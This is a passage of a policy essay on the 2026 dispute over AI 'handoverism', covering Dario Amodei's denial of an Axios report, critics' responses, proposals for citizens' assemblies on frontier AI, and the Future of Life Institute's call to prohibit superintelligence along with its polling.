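Amodei rejected the report the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will". He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. He also said the report had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story.

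The Axios report and Amodei's denial are partly compatible, since Axios described a view among staff about some decisions and Amodei denied wanting to give up free will. Commentators disagree about how much the denial settles. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with everything he knows Amodei has said in public. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

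Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks fits the limited veto fairly well. Someone who lets an AI drive their car or choose their medicine is deciding about their own life and can reverse the decision. The distinction fits less well for jobs. If AI does most of a country's work, people who never agreed to it lose their incomes one task at a time, and the veto doesn't cover that loss.

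Applied to governing, "democratic processes" suggests majority rule through elected governments. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, quotes a September interview in which Amodei said that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company, and that he favoured some joint oversight by democratically elected governments. Such oversight would give no vote to people in countries without free elections, including China's 1.4 billion.

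Amodei's critics in the industry were no more specific. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with" handing society over to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither remark covers what an AI should do when people disagree. Mowshowitz complains that company leaders talk about "doing something democratic" without a plan. He thinks every alternative to handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

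### Deciding whether to build it

Under majority rule, a company that builds a superintelligence most people don't want has overridden them before the AI does anything. Lovely objects that nobody has voted for the technology, and that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build it at all, for example through a citizens' assembly or a referendum. He notes that when Anthropic consulted about 1,000 Americans on the principles Claude should follow, the company itself decided how to use their answers. Amodei had said that representative governments might one day contribute to those principles, but not yet, because legislatures are so slow.

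In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political scientist Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose a global citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt. Every hunter would rather share a stag than catch a hare alone, but each goes after a hare if they expect the others to leave. The hunters need assurance, which takes both verification and a witness they all trust. Outside evaluators can verify what a company is doing, but they can't reassure a rival government if the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds.

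An assembly that decided by majority would apply majority rule to a sample of people who had time to study the question. With 1,000 members drawn at random, a group making up 1% of humanity would have about ten seats, while a language community of 5,000 people would have a 0.06% chance of having any. If humanity were split 51 to 49, the smaller side would be ahead in a random thousand about a quarter of the time, so the assembly would need a clear margin to speak for everyone. As in a stag hunt, where one defector lets the stag escape, every company or government able to build a superintelligence would have something like a veto over a slowdown, whatever the assembly decided.

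The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 and now signed by more than 71,000 people, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. Either scientists or the public can therefore keep the ban in place. "Strong" suggests a supermajority, but the statement doesn't give a figure or specify which public.

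The institute's own evidence comes only from the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports a poll in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that doesn't follow, since the other 95% include people who are undecided.

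Whether 64% support is enough for the prohibition that the statement proposes can depend on the default. Suppose any departure from the default needs two-thirds support. If the default is that companies may build superintelligence, 64% is too few to stop them. If the default is the prohibition, 34% would be enough to keep it in place.
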